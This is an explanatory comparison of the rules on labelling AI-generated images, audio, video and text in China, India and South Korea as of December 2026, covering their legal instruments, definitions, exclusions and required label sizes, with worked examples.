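# Labelling AI-generated media in India, China and South Korea

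## What are the rules, and how did each country arrive at them?

India, China and South Korea each require companies to label some images, recordings and videos as AI-generated. China's rules also cover text. China's detailed rules took effect on 1 September 2025, South Korea's on 22 January 2026 and India's on 20 February 2026. All three countries aim to let people know when a realistic picture or voice did not come from a camera or microphone.

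The three countries' rules are different kinds of law. In China, four government agencies issued administrative measures and tied them to a technical standard. India's IT ministry made labelling a condition of the legal protection that online platforms have. South Korea's parliament passed a statute regulating companies that develop AI or sell products built with it.

### Synthetic media, labels and safe harbour

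Synthetic media are images, sound, video or text made or substantially altered with AI. Examples include an AI-generated photograph of a flood and a genuine recording of a politician in which AI has replaced some of the words. People usually call synthetic media a deepfake when it shows a real person saying or doing something they never said or did.

A company can mark such a file in two ways. A visible label is a notice that a viewer or listener can perceive, such as the words "AI-generated" in the corner of the flood picture or a spoken warning before a cloned voice begins. A hidden mark is information in the file that machines can read and people normally do not notice. Often it is metadata, meaning data stored with the file that describes it: for the flood picture, perhaps the name of the company whose tool made it and a serial number. It can also be a watermark, a faint signal woven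 into the pixels or the sound itself. Content Credentials, an open industry standard from a coalition called C2PA, are a cryptographically signed record of how a file was made and edited. The visible label informs the person looking at the picture. The hidden mark lets a social network's software recognise the picture on upload, so that the network can add a label of its own. (Chinese law uses the terms explicit and implicit label for the same pair.)

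Safe harbour is a platform's legal protection from liability for what its users post. If a user uploads a fake clip of a bank's chief executive recommending a fraudulent investment, the user is liable for the fraud. The video site is protected if it has met the law's conditions for safe harbour, but otherwise it can be liable too.

The instruments stand as follows in December 2026.

| Country | Instrument | Date | Standing |
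|---|---|---|---|
| China | Deep synthesis provisions | Effective January 2023 | In force |
| China | Interim measures on generative AI | 2023 | In force |
| China | Labelling measures and standard GB 45438-2025 | Effective 1 September 2025 | In force |
| India | Ministry advisories to platforms | 26 December 2023 and 15 March 2024 | Guidance |
| India | First draft of the labelling rules | 22 October 2025 | Superseded |
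| India | IT Amendment Rules, 2026 | Effective 20 February 2026 | In force |
| India | Further draft amendments | 30 March 2026, with an addition on 21 April | Proposal |
| South Korea | AI Basic Act and Enforcement Decree | Effective 22 January 2026 | In force, with most fines deferred |
| South Korea | Guidelines on generative AI transparency | January 2026 | Guidance |

### China: administrative measures with a technical standard

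China moved first, and in stages. The Provisions on the Administration of Deep Synthesis Internet Information Services came into force in January 2023. "Deep synthesis" is the regulators' term for generating or altering media with algorithms. The provisions already required a hidden mark (Article 16) and a visible label on output that could mislead or confuse the public (Article 17). The Interim Measures for the Management of Generative AI Services followed later in 2023. These rules did not specify where in a video the label belonged, what to write into the metadata, or what a social network should do with an unmarked file.

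By then the harms were widely known in China. Geopolitechs describes several in *China's new rule requiring tech companies to label AI-generated content*. During the National Day holiday of October 2024, videos used a cloned voice of Lei Jun, the chief executive of the electronics maker Xiaomi, to complain about traffic jams and holiday schedules and hurl vulgar insults. They drew more than 120 million views. In January 2025, after an earthquake at Shigatse in Tibet, an AI-generated picture of a child trapped under rubble circulated widely. In March 2025 a user surnamed Xu had an app write a story about a top celebrity losing a fortune gambling abroad. Many readers took the celebrity to be the singer Jay Chou, whose management company had to deny the story.

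These incidents are better read as examples of harms that officials already had in view than as causes of the labelling measures. The Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the lead regulator, published a draft in September 2024, some weeks before the Lei Jun videos, and the final text is dated 7 March 2025, three days before Xu's rumour. The authorities also did not need a labelling rule to deal with Xu, who received eight days of administrative detention for the rumour itself. The police announced their findings on 14 March 2025. Inside Privacy (2025) reports that the CAC released the finished measures the same day.

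The CAC issued the measures jointly with the police ministry, the broadcasting regulator and the ministry in charge of industry and telecommunications. A mandatory national standard on labelling methods, GB 45438-2025, approved by the country's standards authorities, accompanies the measures. The measures set out who must label and what a label has to achieve, and the standard specifies the technical method. Article 11 of the measures requires service providers to comply with mandatory national standards. The measures and the standard both took effect on 1 September 2025, after a transition of nearly six months that the regulators allowed so that companies could study the rules and build the necessary functions.

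Zhang Linghan, a law professor at China University of Political Science and Law, said in Geopolitechs that the drafters gave considerable attention to what platforms must do when a producer uploads content without a required label. That concern explains why the final text covers the company that generates the content, the platform that spreads it, the user who posts it and the app store that lists the tool.

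China's labelling rules are "administrative measures", which government agencies make, rather than a statute from the legislature, and this affects how they are enforced. Article 13 sets no penalty of its own, according to the English translation in *Measures for Labeling of AI-Generated Synthetic Content* (2025), an entry in AGORA's database of AI laws. It leaves the internet, telecommunications, police and broadcasting authorities to handle violations under other laws and regulations. The agencies can, however, build labelling into procedures they already run. Providers must hand over material about their labels when they file an algorithm with the regulator or undergo a security assessment.

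China's labelling rules have been in force for fifteen months, and the agencies are using them. In October 2026, China Briefing's *2026 AI Regulations in China* reported that enforcement of AI rules had intensified during the year, and that the labelling requirements were one of the main reasons.

### India: a condition on safe harbour

India had no separate AI law and, instead of writing one, used its existing rules for online platforms. Section 79 of the Information Technology Act, 2000 gives safe harbour to an "intermediary". Freshfields's *India targets deepfakes and AI-generated content* describes this in essence as anyone who receives, stores or sends content on another person's behalf. To keep the protection, an intermediary must exercise due diligence, and the IT Rules of February 2021 set out what that involves. The Ministry of Electronics and Information Technology (MeitY) can add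 to these requirements when it wants something new from platforms.

Deepfakes of celebrities made the subject a higher priority for the ministry. In November 2023, a fake video that put the film actor Rashmika Mandanna's face on another woman's body spread widely on Indian social media and caused a public outcry. MeitY first responded by sending platforms advisories on 26 December 2023 and 15 March 2024. The second advised them to label synthetic content or embed a permanent identifier in it. Advisories are a weak tool, though, because they set out what the ministry expects under the existing rules, and a platform can dispute the ministry's interpretation of them.

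Binding text took almost two more years. On 22 October 2025 MeitY published a draft amendment to the IT Rules that would have required labels on "synthetically generated information" (SGI). A separate amendment to the same rules bears the same date, so "the October 2025 amendment" can refer to either. The separate amendment, described on the website of Digital India, the government's digital programme, concerns safeguards around orders to remove unlawful content, not labelling, and took effect on 15 November 2025.

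MeitY published the final labelling rules in the official gazette on 10 February 2026, and they came into force ten days later. According to *AI And Accountability* (Viswanath, 2026), an analysis from the law firm CMS INDUSLAW, the draft definition of SGI could have covered text on its own, whereas the final one covers only audio and visual material. The final rules also exempt routine editing and drop the draft's proposal that a label fill 10 per cent of the picture. The draft dealt with services that help users to create SGI, and the final rules also bind services that only help to spread it.

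MeitY also used the 2026 amendments to shorten the deadlines for removing all unlawful content, not just AI-generated content. The technology trade association CCIA objected in its *Explainer on India's 2026 Amendments to the IT Rules* (2026) that the new deadlines had not appeared in the October consultation, and that ten days' notice left little time to build anything. CCIA has an obvious interest in lighter rules, but the dates support its complaint. Chinese companies had nearly six months between the publication of their rules and the date they took effect.

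A platform that breaches the rules loses its safe harbour. Under the amendment, a platform that removes SGI in compliance with the rules does not breach the conditions of section 79, according to the Indian legal news site Bar and Bench (2026). A platform in doubt about a video therefore has an incentive to take it down, because leaving it up risks the platform's protection.

The rules bind intermediaries, and a company that offers a chatbot or an image generator may not be one, since its output is arguably its own and not another person's. According to ANI's *AI Safe Harbour Rules* (2026), the government told Parliament on 29 July 2026 that whether an AI service is an intermediary depends on the nature of the service and the functions it performs. This reply did not settle the question. A social network with a built-in image tool plainly falls under the rules, but it is less certain that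 a company selling only the tool does.

India's changes to its IT Rules took effect in February 2026, but some Indian newspapers still described them as proposals in August. On 6 August, the junior IT minister, Jitin Prasada, told the Lok Sabha, the lower house of Parliament, that the government had strengthened the rules and that platforms now had three hours, down from 36, to remove unlawful content after an official notice. IANS reported this correctly in *Govt strengthens framework to curb AI-generated deepfakes* (2026). On the same day, The New Indian Express ran *Govt proposes three-hour deadline for takedown of unlawful AI content* (2026), with the words "under draft IT Rules" in the headline. A day later, *MeitY unveils tougher rules for AI content* (Singh, 2026) described what platforms would have to do if the changes took effect.

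Part of the confusion may arise because there is also a real draft. MeitY published further draft amendments on 30 March 2026, and on 21 April it added a proposal that a label stay on screen for the whole length of a video, as ThePrint reported in *Govt pitches continuous on-screen label for AI-generated content* (2026). The ministry took comments until 7 May. The more significant change would make compliance with any written advisory, direction or guideline from MeitY part of due diligence, so a platform could lose its safe harbour for ignoring one. The draft would require each such document to state its legal basis and be consistent with the Act. Critics reply that the ministry could still hold platforms liable over instructions that neither Parliament nor a court had examined.

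In late August the advisory clause was still a proposal. An official told Hindustan Times that the ministry might notify it separately from the rest (*MeitY set to notify portion of IT Rules for stricter compliances*, 2026). No notification appears to have followed by early December, so the February text remains the law.

Meanwhile, the Indian government continues to issue advisories. Hindustan Times' *Centre asks OTT platforms, news sites to time-stamp visuals* (2026) describes one dated 4 November, in which the government asked streaming services and news sites to take greater care in nine areas, including AI-generated content. It had given similar directions to private satellite television channels less than two weeks earlier.

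### South Korea: a statute on AI companies

South Korea took the longest route to its rules. The National Assembly passed the AI Basic Act in December 2024 and gave the government just over a year to prepare for it. Labelling is a small part of the Act. According to *South Korea's AI Basic Act* (Lee, 2026), a study for the Stimson Center, a Washington think tank, lawmakers often say that 80 to 90 per cent of the Act promotes the AI industry. The rest sets duties for "AI business operators", companies that develop AI or offer products and services using it.

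The scandal most often associated with the Act took place in 2024, when Korean users of the messaging app Telegram generated sexually explicit material with AI, most of it depicting underage girls. Lee lists this among the social harms that the Act is supposed to reduce, along with the abusive language of the chatbot iLuda, which its maker withdrew within two weeks of its launch in 2021. But a label does little for a girl whose face is in the picture, and the National Assembly responded more directly with a separate law in 2024 that made it a crime even to view sexually explicit deepfakes.

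Political fakes came later, during the 2025 presidential campaign, when AI-generated photographs showed the candidate Lee Jae Myung bowing to a statue of Mao Zedong. The Act had passed by then, but the Ministry of Science and ICT (MSIT) was still deciding how the labelling duty would work.

That work was left to an enforcement decree, the secondary legislation in which a Korean ministry fills in the details of a statute. MSIT had promised a draft by the end of June 2025 and published it on 8 September. Its 34 provisions included a duty to label the output of generative AI. An updated draft followed on 12 November for a 40-day period of public comment. In a December survey by the industry group Startup Alliance, 98 per cent of 101 local AI start-ups did not feel ready to comply. At least one lawmaker proposed delaying the Act until January 2029. The Act and the decree both took effect as planned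 on 22 January 2026, but the government promised not to impose most fines for at least the first year.

The ministry's guidelines form a third layer below these two, and one set covers the transparency of generative AI. According to the International Trade Administration's *South Korea AI Basic Act*, a US government briefing for American exporters, the three layers together require a company to tell users in advance that a product uses generative AI. The company may also have to disclose that a particular output is AI-made, especially when people could mistake an image, video or recording for reality. The guidelines distinguish output that stays inside a service, such as a character in a game, from files that users can download or share, and call for clearer marking of the files.

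Unlike India's rules, the Act focuses on companies that make or supply AI. It clearly covers the maker of an image generator, while it is unclear whether India's rules do. A person who uses the generator to make and post a fake is not an AI business operator, so other Korean laws matter more in that case.

Lee gives the example of Grok, the AI model of Elon Musk's company xAI. In January 2026, the month the AI Basic Act took effect, Grok could turn ordinary photographs of people into sexually explicit ones. Under the Act, xAI would have had to watermark those pictures and could have been fined for not doing so. Anyone who made such a picture in order to distribute it would face up to five years in prison under a separate law, South Korea's law on sexual violence.

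## Which images, recordings and texts must be labelled?

The pictures that Grok made in January 2026 were realistic images of actual people, which all three countries' definitions cover. Much other AI output is harder to classify, such as school essays, touched-up holiday photographs, cartoons, subtitles and pictures of handbags for online shops. China's rules start from whether AI made the item, and India's from whether people could mistake it for a real person or event. South Korea uses both tests, with a light labelling duty for everything that generative AI produces and a heavier one for output that is hard to tell from reality.

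### China: anything AI generates, including text

Article 3 of the Cyberspace Administration of China's *Measures for Identifying Synthetic Content Generated by Artificial Intelligence* (2025) defines synthetic content as "text, images, audio, video, virtual scenes and other information" that AI generates or synthesises. A virtual scene is an interactive environment, such as a showroom that a customer walks through in a headset. The content need not look real, so the definition includes a poem or a drawing of a purple cat.

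Only the hidden mark applies across that whole range. Article 5 requires it under Article 16 of the 2023 deep synthesis provisions, which covers whatever a company's service generates or edits. The visible label has a narrower trigger. Article 4 requires one only where the service falls under the first paragraph of Article 17 of the 2023 provisions, the rule on output that could confuse the public. That paragraph lists five kinds of service:

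1. chatbots, writing tools and similar services that imitate a person in generating or editing text;
2. synthetic voices and voice imitation, and editing that significantly changes the features that identify a speaker;
3. tools that generate, swap or manipulate faces and poses, and editing that significantly changes the features that identify someone in a picture or video;
4. immersive, lifelike scenes;
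5. any other service that generates content or significantly alters it.

The fifth item would cover almost any generator, so whether a label is required depends largely on the opening condition about confusion. Neither instrument specifies how likely the confusion must be or who must be confused. A company that is unsure has little reason not to label everything.

Only Article 9 allows a tool to provide such content without a visible label. The user must ask for an unlabelled copy, the user agreement must make the user responsible for labelling, and the company must keep a log for at least six months.

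### India: realistic sound and pictures of people and events

India's first draft was nearly as broad as the Chinese definition. MeitY's *Information Technology (Intermediary Guidelines and Digital Media Ethics Code) Amendment Rules, 2025* (2025) defined SGI as any information that someone creates or alters with a computer, artificially or algorithmically, so that it "reasonably appears to be authentic or true". The draft did not mention people or events and had no exclusions. An AI-drafted email giving the correct time of a meeting would have qualified because it appears to be true.

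A week after India's draft came out, AZB & Partners' *MeitY Proposes New Media Labelling obligations under Intermediary Rules* (2025) listed what its wording could cover: photo enhancement, image restoration, automated translation, colour correction, AI-processed medical scans, animated teaching visuals, films, and filtered personal photographs. The firm was particularly concerned about the word "modification", because blurring a background is also a modification. It also had a more basic objection, that the draft regulated content by how it was made rather than by whether it deceived or harmed anyone.

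The final definition is Rule 2(1)(wa), which the government information portal Vikaspedia reproduces in full. SGI must still be computer-made and appear "real, authentic or true", but it must now also be audio, visual or audio-visual. It must depict an individual or event in a way that is, or that people are likely to perceive as, "indistinguishable from a natural person or a real-world event". An AI-written news article therefore needs no label in India, even if it is false, although Freshfields notes that platforms must still deal with unlawful text under their older duties.

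The final rules also take three kinds of work out of the definition. Each exclusion has a condition, which Freshfields summarise as follows:

- Routine or good-faith editing, such as formatting, colour adjustment, transcription and compression, as long as it does not materially alter the substance, context or meaning of the original.
- Routine or good-faith preparation of documents, including presentations, PDFs, teaching and training materials and research outputs, as long as the result is not a false document or false electronic record.
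- Work that improves accessibility, clarity, quality, translation or searchability, as long as it alters no material part of the original.

The ministry explained these exclusions in a set of frequently asked questions on 11 February 2026, the day after it published the rules, as ThePrint's *AI-assisted content for educational purpose, clarity exempt from synthetic labelling* reported. An online copy of the answers, MeitY's *IT Act & Rules*, lists cropping, noise reduction, brightness correction, subtitles, audio descriptions and the blurring of faces or number plates for privacy as examples of what is not SGI. Its examples of SGI include a cloned voice, a realistic reconstruction of an event and a picture of someone at an event that never happened. The Mainstream's *India clarifies exemptions for good-faith AI use under new synthetic content rules* adds that summaries and search tags are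 exempt, but that the exclusion for documents does not cover forged identity cards, certificates and official letters. The answers are not law, and the ministry tells readers to rely on the rules themselves.

Cyril Amarchand Mangaldas' *Summary Note* (2026) says the final rules clarify an ambiguous definition. That is fair for translation, colour correction and teaching materials, and most of the uses on AZB's list are now excluded. But none of the exclusion lists includes films, so they don't exempt a film-maker who uses AI to put a realistic actor in a realistic scene. The final rules also only partly address AZB's basic complaint. A harmless but realistic AI video still needs a label, and the rules deal with harm in a different part.

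In India, Rule 3(3) requires services that help users make or spread synthetically generated information to take reasonable technical measures against certain kinds of it and to label the rest. The forbidden kinds include sexual images of people who did not consent, false documents, and false depictions of people or events that are likely to deceive. India therefore prohibits the fakes that worry people most instead of requiring labels on them. The labelling duty covers material such as an avatar that a presenter has agreed to, or an acknowledged reconstruction of a train crash. The rules do not settle whether a realistic fake is permitted if it has a large label across it. One could argue that it is, because the label stops it from deceiving anyone.

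### South Korea: a second tier for output that passes for real

In South Korea, Article 31(2) of the AI Basic Act requires a business that provides generative AI, or a product using it, to indicate that the output came from generative AI. According to a summary by the law firm Cooley, the Act defines generative AI as AI that imitates the structure and features of its input data to produce output such as text, images, sound and video. This definition covers the poem and the purple cat, as China's rules do.

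The third paragraph covers "virtual" sound, images or video that are "difficult to distinguish from the real ones" (translated in Park 2026, *Emulating Brussels but Recalibrating in Seoul*). Officials and lawyers call this deepfake output, but the term is misleading because the output need not depict a real person, or any person at all. The paragraph does not cover text, so an invented news story is ordinary output no matter how convincing it is.

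Once a file leaves the service that made it, the required mark depends on the file's tier. A company may give ordinary output a mark that only machines can read, provided that it tells the user at least once, in text or speech, that AI made the file. Deepfake output needs a mark that people can perceive. Asia Business Daily's *When and How Should AI-Generated Content Be Labeled?* describes this requirement as having no exceptions, though the Act lets companies position the notice on artistic works so that it does not spoil the audience's enjoyment.

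Park, a law professor at Seoul National University, thinks that the two tiers make up for a drafting error. As he reads the statute, its second and third paragraphs impose largely the same obligation, so the ministry had to distinguish them through the enforcement decree and the guidelines. The decree is binding. The guidelines, which contain most of the practical examples, are interpretive and likely to change, according to Eichen in *A window into South Korea's AI Basic Act*. The basic distinction between the tiers is therefore firm, but the ministry can revise the examples a company relies on.

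The third paragraph refers to an "AI system" rather than to generative AI, which probably works in the public's favour. The translation published by Georgetown University's research centre CSET, *Framework Act on the Development of Artificial Intelligence and Establishment of Trust* (2025), defines an AI system as one that infers "results such as predictions, recommendations, and decisions" with some degree of autonomy. Pictures are not on that list, but the words "such as" leave open whether they count. The maker of a face-swapping tool would thus gain little by arguing that its product is not generative.

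Shin & Kim's *AI Basic Act Update* (2026) lists two exceptions to South Korea's notice and labelling requirements. A company may skip all or part of them where the use of AI is apparent, for instance from the name of the service or from the output itself, or where it uses the AI solely for its own internal business.

A bigger limit on the Korean duty is that it depends on who supplies the content. Shin & Kim's *The AI Basic Act and the Content Industry* (2026) gives the example of a film whose makers use AI to make an actor look younger. The developer of the technology and the company that sells it to film-makers as a service must both comply. The film company does not have to, because it counts as a user of AI, and neither does the streaming platform, because it only delivers the finished film. In effect, the duty applies to the file the tool produces and may not cover the film the audience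 watches.

### Work that is only partly AI

Very little of this content is entirely human-made or entirely AI-generated. For example, AI may replace some of the words in a genuine recording of a politician, and the altered part may last half a second.

In India the length of an alteration does not matter. The definition covers information that someone has "modified or altered", and the exclusion for editing does not apply if the change is material to the substance, context or meaning. Replacing "will" with "won't" is clearly a material change, but removing hiss from an entire recording is not.

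Chinese law has two thresholds. The hidden mark applies, under the 2023 provisions, to content that a service generates or edits, while the visible label applies to editing that significantly changes someone's identifying features or the content itself. The altered speech meets both. The lower threshold is not entirely certain, because Article 3 of the 2025 measures covers what AI generates and synthesises and does not mention editing. A company could therefore argue that a photograph its software merely sharpened is not synthetic content. Unlike India's rules, the measures have no list of exclusions to settle the question.

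South Korea's Act sets no minimum amount of editing that triggers the labelling requirement. The film example shows that a partial change can be enough, since a tool that makes an actor look younger alters real footage, and its provider has to label the output. It is unclear how small a change would not need a label. The only exception available to a company whose app offers a one-tap "improve" button is the one for obvious AI use, which was designed for a different problem.

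### Seven examples

The table below applies the definitions to seven items. In the Chinese column, item numbers refer to the list in Article 17 of the deep synthesis provisions, and any other articles cited are from the 2025 measures. The Korean column assumes that the file comes straight from a company's AI tool.

| Item | China | India | South Korea |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot essay | Visible label and hidden mark: Arts. 4 and 5, item 1 | No label: text is outside Rule 2(1)(wa) | Label as ordinary output: Art. 31(2) |
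| Beautified selfie | Visible label if the edit significantly changes identifying features: item 3. Hidden mark probable: Art. 5 | No label if the edit is routine, in good faith and not material: editing exclusion | Doubtful: no threshold for editing in Art. 31(2) or (3) |
| Cartoon | Hidden mark: Art. 5. Visible label only if the public may be confused: item 5 | No label: nobody would take it for a real person or event, Rule 2(1)(wa) | Label as ordinary output: Art. 31(2) |
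| Cloned-voice song | Audible label and hidden mark: Arts. 4 and 5, item 2 | Label: Rule 2(1)(wa). Forbidden if it deceives: Rule 3(3) | Label as deepfake output: Art. 31(3) |
| Face-swapped politician | Visible label and hidden mark: Arts. 4 and 5, item 3 | Forbidden if it is likely to deceive: Rule 3(3). Otherwise label | Label as deepfake output: Art. 31(3) |
| Real video with AI subtitles | Doubtful: Art. 3 covers text and does not exclude subtitles | No label: accessibility exclusion | Subtitles at most ordinary output, Art. 31(2); the footage is real, so Art. 31(3) does not apply |
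| AI-made product photo | Hidden mark: Art. 5. Visible label if shoppers may take it for a photograph: item 5 | No label if it shows only the product: no individual or event, Rule 2(1)(wa) | Label as deepfake output if it passes for a photograph: Art. 31(3) |

The three countries differ most clearly on the AI-generated essay. The rules in China and South Korea cover it, but India's do not, however realistic it is.

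An AI caricature of a prime minister depicts an individual, but nobody would mistake it for a photograph, so it does not meet India's test for labelling. In South Korea, animated webtoons (comics made for reading online) do not count as deepfake output and an invisible watermark is enough, according to Digital Today's *South Korea to enforce AI Framework Act requiring watermarking of AI-generated content*.

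Whether a selfie edited with a beauty filter must be labelled in India depends largely on how the picture is used. The ministry's examples of harmless edits include cropping and adjusting brightness, but not smoothing skin or slimming a jaw, as beauty filters do. The exclusion for harmless edits refers to context and meaning as well as substance. A slimmer jaw probably changes nothing that matters in a holiday album, but it matters if the same woman posts the picture as the "after" photograph in an advertisement for diet pills, where it is the evidence that the pills work. Software that examines only the file cannot distinguish these uses, because the file is identical in both.

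India explicitly excludes subtitles from its labelling requirement, provided that any translation is faithful. Subtitles that attribute new words to a speaker are not excluded, because they alter a material part of the content. China and South Korea have no such explicit exclusion, so a lawyer has to work out whether a program that transcribes speech is "generating" text or just recording it, and whether a label on the subtitles would lead viewers to think that the video is fake.

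The pattern reverses for product photos, where India's definition is the exception. An AI-generated picture of a leather bag that was never made could mislead a buyer, and it is deepfake output on the wording of the Korean Act. It falls outside the Indian definition because it shows neither an individual nor an event, though it would probably be covered if an AI-generated model were carrying the bag.

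### What "indistinguishable from a natural person" leaves open

The AI-made model only probably needs a label because the Indian definition does not make clear whether the person shown has to exist. "Natural person" is the legal term for a human being as opposed to a company, and an invented face can be indistinguishable from a human being's without resembling anyone in particular. On that reading, the model needs a label. Alternatively, the rule could concern only impersonation, in which case a face that belongs to no one would not need one. Vikaspedia's plain-language explanation refers to media that can "realistically appear like a real person", which fits either reading, while the ministry's example of a virtual human "speaking as a real person" slightly favours the second. The first still seems better, because the definition covers "any individual" and an invented doctor recommending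 a medicine deceives viewers whether or not the doctor resembles a real person.

The definition applies where people are "likely" to perceive a fake as real, but it does not specify which people. A forensic analyst, a teenager who uses image generators daily and a pensioner watching on a cracked phone may disagree about the same clip. South Korea has the same gap. Its enforcement decree directs companies to consider users' age, physical abilities and social circumstances, but according to Shin & Kim, this governs how a company presents the notice, not whether the output is realistic enough to need one.

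The term "event" is no easier to apply. An AI video of a leopard walking through a Mumbai office presumably shows an event, while a still portrait of the same leopard presumably does not. Pictures of a cracked dam or an empty supermarket shelf are harder to classify because they show a state of affairs, yet they could cause more panic than either the video or the portrait.

Forged documents fit the definition of SGI worst of all. Rule 3(3) forbids SGI that amounts to a false document, and the ministry's answers mention fabricated identity cards, certificates and official letters. But content is SGI only if it depicts an individual or an event. An identity card has a photograph of a person, but a forged letter from a tax office depicts neither. Either the drafters meant "event" to include acts such as issuing a letter, or the prohibition covers fewer forgeries than the ministry's list implies.

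## How large and how visible must the label be?

China specifies a label's wording, position, letter height and time on screen. India's rules require a label to be prominent but leave the measurements to the company. An earlier draft would have required the label to cover a tenth of the picture. In South Korea, the form of the label depends on how realistic the output is and whether it leaves the service that made it. A label designed for one country may therefore not meet the rules in the others.

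### China: measurements for each medium

The Cyberspace Administration of China's labelling measures set only loose requirements for a label's size and visibility. An image, for example, must carry a prominent sign at an appropriate place. The numerical requirements are in the accompanying standard, GB 45438-2025, *Cybersecurity technology—Labeling method for content generated by artificial intelligence* (Standardization Administration of China, 2025).

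A written or spoken label must name the technology and say how the content was made. The company can name the technology as 人工智能 ("artificial intelligence") or "AI", and describe the process as 生成 ("generated"), 合成 ("synthesised") or both. A label as short as "AI生成" ("AI-generated") therefore passes. The standard's sample pictures use a longer, eight-character version, 人工智能生成合成 ("generated and synthesised by artificial intelligence"). On a literal reading, the English label "AI-generated" would not pass, because it contains neither 生成 nor 合成.

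The requirements for each medium are as follows.

| Medium | Form | Position | Minimum size and time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text | Words, or a corner mark containing "AI" | Beginning, end or a suitable point in the middle | None, but font and colour must be clear |
| Image | Words | Edge or corner | Lettering 5% of the shortest side |
| Audio | Spoken words, or a rhythm | Beginning, end or a suitable point in the middle | None, but speech must be at normal speed |
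| Video | Words | Edge or corner of the opening picture; end and middle optional | Lettering 5% of the shortest side, for at least 2 seconds at normal playing speed |
| Virtual scene | Words | Edge or corner of the opening picture; later points optional | Lettering 5% of the shortest side |
| Screen of a chatbot or app | Words | Beside the content, or at the top, bottom or background of the screen | No size, but the words must stay on display |

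The 5 per cent refers to the height of the letters, not the area of the label. For a non-rectangular image, such as a round profile picture, the company measures the shortest side of the rectangle that would enclose it.

A corner mark reading "AI" is enough for an essay, but the label on a picture must name both the technology and the process in words, so an icon alone is not enough. For images and videos, the standard requires a legible font but does not mention colour. White lettering on a snowfield would fail even if it met the 5 per cent size requirement, because the standard defines a visible label as one that users can clearly perceive.

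In China, a company may label audio with the rhythm "short-long, short-short" instead of a spoken notice. The rhythm is Morse code for the letters A and I. Geopolitechs' English translation, *China's mandatory national standards on AI generated content labeling*, omits the pause between the two letters, which turns the rhythm into the Morse letter L. The rhythm is short and works in any language, but a listener who doesn't know the convention will notice only some beeps.

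A spoken notice must be at normal speed, which the standard puts at about 120 to 160 Chinese characters a minute. At that pace the eight-character phrase takes three to four seconds. The company puts the notice before or after the synthetic sound, or at a suitable point within it. For voice assistants, customer-service lines and satellite navigation, "before" and "after" apply to each exchange, so a frequent user could hear the notice dozens of times a day. For audio, the measures let a company avoid this repetition by putting a prominent sign on the app's screen instead.

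Chatbots have the same choice for text. A permanent line reading "AI-generated" at the foot of the window is enough while the user reads the answer there. If the service lets the user download, copy or export the answer, Article 4 requires the company to make sure the file contains a visible label. For pictures, a line in the window is not enough, because Article 4 requires the label to be on the image itself.

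The wording is different when a social network adds the notice to something a user has uploaded. The network must tell viewers that the item is AI-generated, that it may be, or that the network suspects it is, depending on the evidence in the file and on what the user has declared.

Geopolitechs says regulators published the standard alongside the measures because companies were frustrated with ambiguous rules without practical guidance. It adds that such a standard can matter more in practice to compliance staff than the law itself. The label's modest size fits the aim Zhang Linghan described to Geopolitechs of stopping as much false information as possible without affecting the user's experience.

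### India: the 10 per cent label and what replaced it

MeitY's draft of October 2025 contained a much larger figure. It would have required services that let people create synthetic media to add a notice "covering at least ten percent of the surface area of the visual display" or, for sound, one audible "during the initial ten percent of its duration". The draft set no minimum size for the labels that large social networks add to users' uploads, requiring only that they be "appropriate". A clip made with a network's own tool could therefore have needed a banner, while a similar clip made on a home computer and uploaded needed only a caption.

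The wording was also unclear. "The visual display" could mean the picture or the screen showing it, and for a small picture on a large monitor the required label size would differ greatly between the two. The audio rule could mean that the notice had to last for the whole of the first tenth or only occur at some point within it.

The 10% requirement was a problem because the draft defined synthetic content so broadly. A notice could have covered a tenth of a restored photograph or filtered holiday snap, even if its owner had made only minor edits.

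The draft drew detailed comments from lawyers and others. According to *AI Generated Content and Combating Deepfakes* (2026), by the Indian law firm Nishith Desai Associates, the final text appears to include several suggestions from the firm and other participants. Critics of the number argued largely that one figure cannot suit every kind of file. According to Mondaq's *MeitY Notifies the IT Amendment Rules 2026*, the replacement keeps synthetic content identifiable without setting standards that may not apply to every category of it. Singh reports that observers similarly thought the new test allowed for technical and creative differences.

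Under the final rules, a company must label permitted synthetic content prominently, so that the label is easily noticeable and adequately perceivable. Audio must begin with a prominent spoken notice. The label must let users identify the content as synthetic at once, as Nishith Desai Associates explain, but the company decides its size and format. The rules do not prescribe the label's wording or language, so it is unclear whether an English label on a video for Tamil speakers would be enough.

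MeitY's published answers to questions describe a clear and prominent label that is visible to all users, without specifying measurements. They give a "remove watermark" button as an example of a feature that a service may not offer. In China, by contrast, a user who accepts responsibility for labelling can ask for a copy without a visible label.

Some online guides to the Indian rules still give 10 per cent as the minimum, but that figure comes from the draft and never became law. The Election Commission's advisories to political parties specify separate label sizes, which may add to the confusion.

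MeitY's April 2026 proposal is stricter about how long the label must stay on screen. It would replace the wording on "prominent visibility in the visual display" in Rule 3(3)(a)(ii). According to Deccan Chronicle's *Govt Proposes Stricter AI Norms* (2026), the new wording would require "continuous and clearly visible display" of the label "throughout the duration of the content". ThePrint reports that the change would affect short-video platforms, political advertisers and news broadcasters that use AI-generated pictures.

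The proposal concerns how long the label stays visible and would not bring back the 10 per cent size requirement. Its new wording applies only to visual displays, so the rules for audio would not change, and someone who tuned in halfway through a synthetic podcast would still hear no notice.

The phrase "the content" could be unclear in mixed programmes. If a half-hour news bulletin contains six seconds of AI-generated footage, ThePrint's account suggests that the label would appear for six seconds, because it stays for as long as the AI-generated content runs. A cautious broadcaster might worry that "the content" means the whole bulletin, but labelling the full half hour would mislead viewers, since nearly all the footage is genuine.

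The ministry appears not to have put the proposal into force by early December. The present rule sets no minimum display time, but it still requires the label to be "prominent", and a company would struggle to argue that one second of small print in a ten-minute video meets that requirement.

### South Korea: what users can perceive

South Korea's enforcement decree does not set a percentage. Companies must consider their users' age, abilities and circumstances, so the right label depends on the audience. A caption that suits an app for accountants may not suit one for seven-year-olds, who might need a spoken notice.

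The form of the label also depends on which of the two tiers the output is in. Deepfake output needs a mark that people can see or hear, so an invisible watermark alone is not enough.

For ordinary output, a machine-readable mark is enough once the company has told the user that AI made the item. The user can then save a cartoon, for example, with no visible label. A friend who receives the cartoon will not have seen the company's message, so to them the drawing will look like any other.

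The ministry's transparency guidelines are more flexible about output that stays inside a service than about files that users download or share. According to a newsletter on the Act from Chambers, a legal directory, these guidelines changed more than any of the others after about four months of comments from interested parties.

In a computer game, for example, the company controls everything on the screen while the player talks to an AI-generated character, so a notice in the menu or beside the character can serve as the label. If the player saves a clip of a lifelike character and posts it on a social network, the menu does not go with it. Viewers have only the file, so the file needs a mark they can see or hear.

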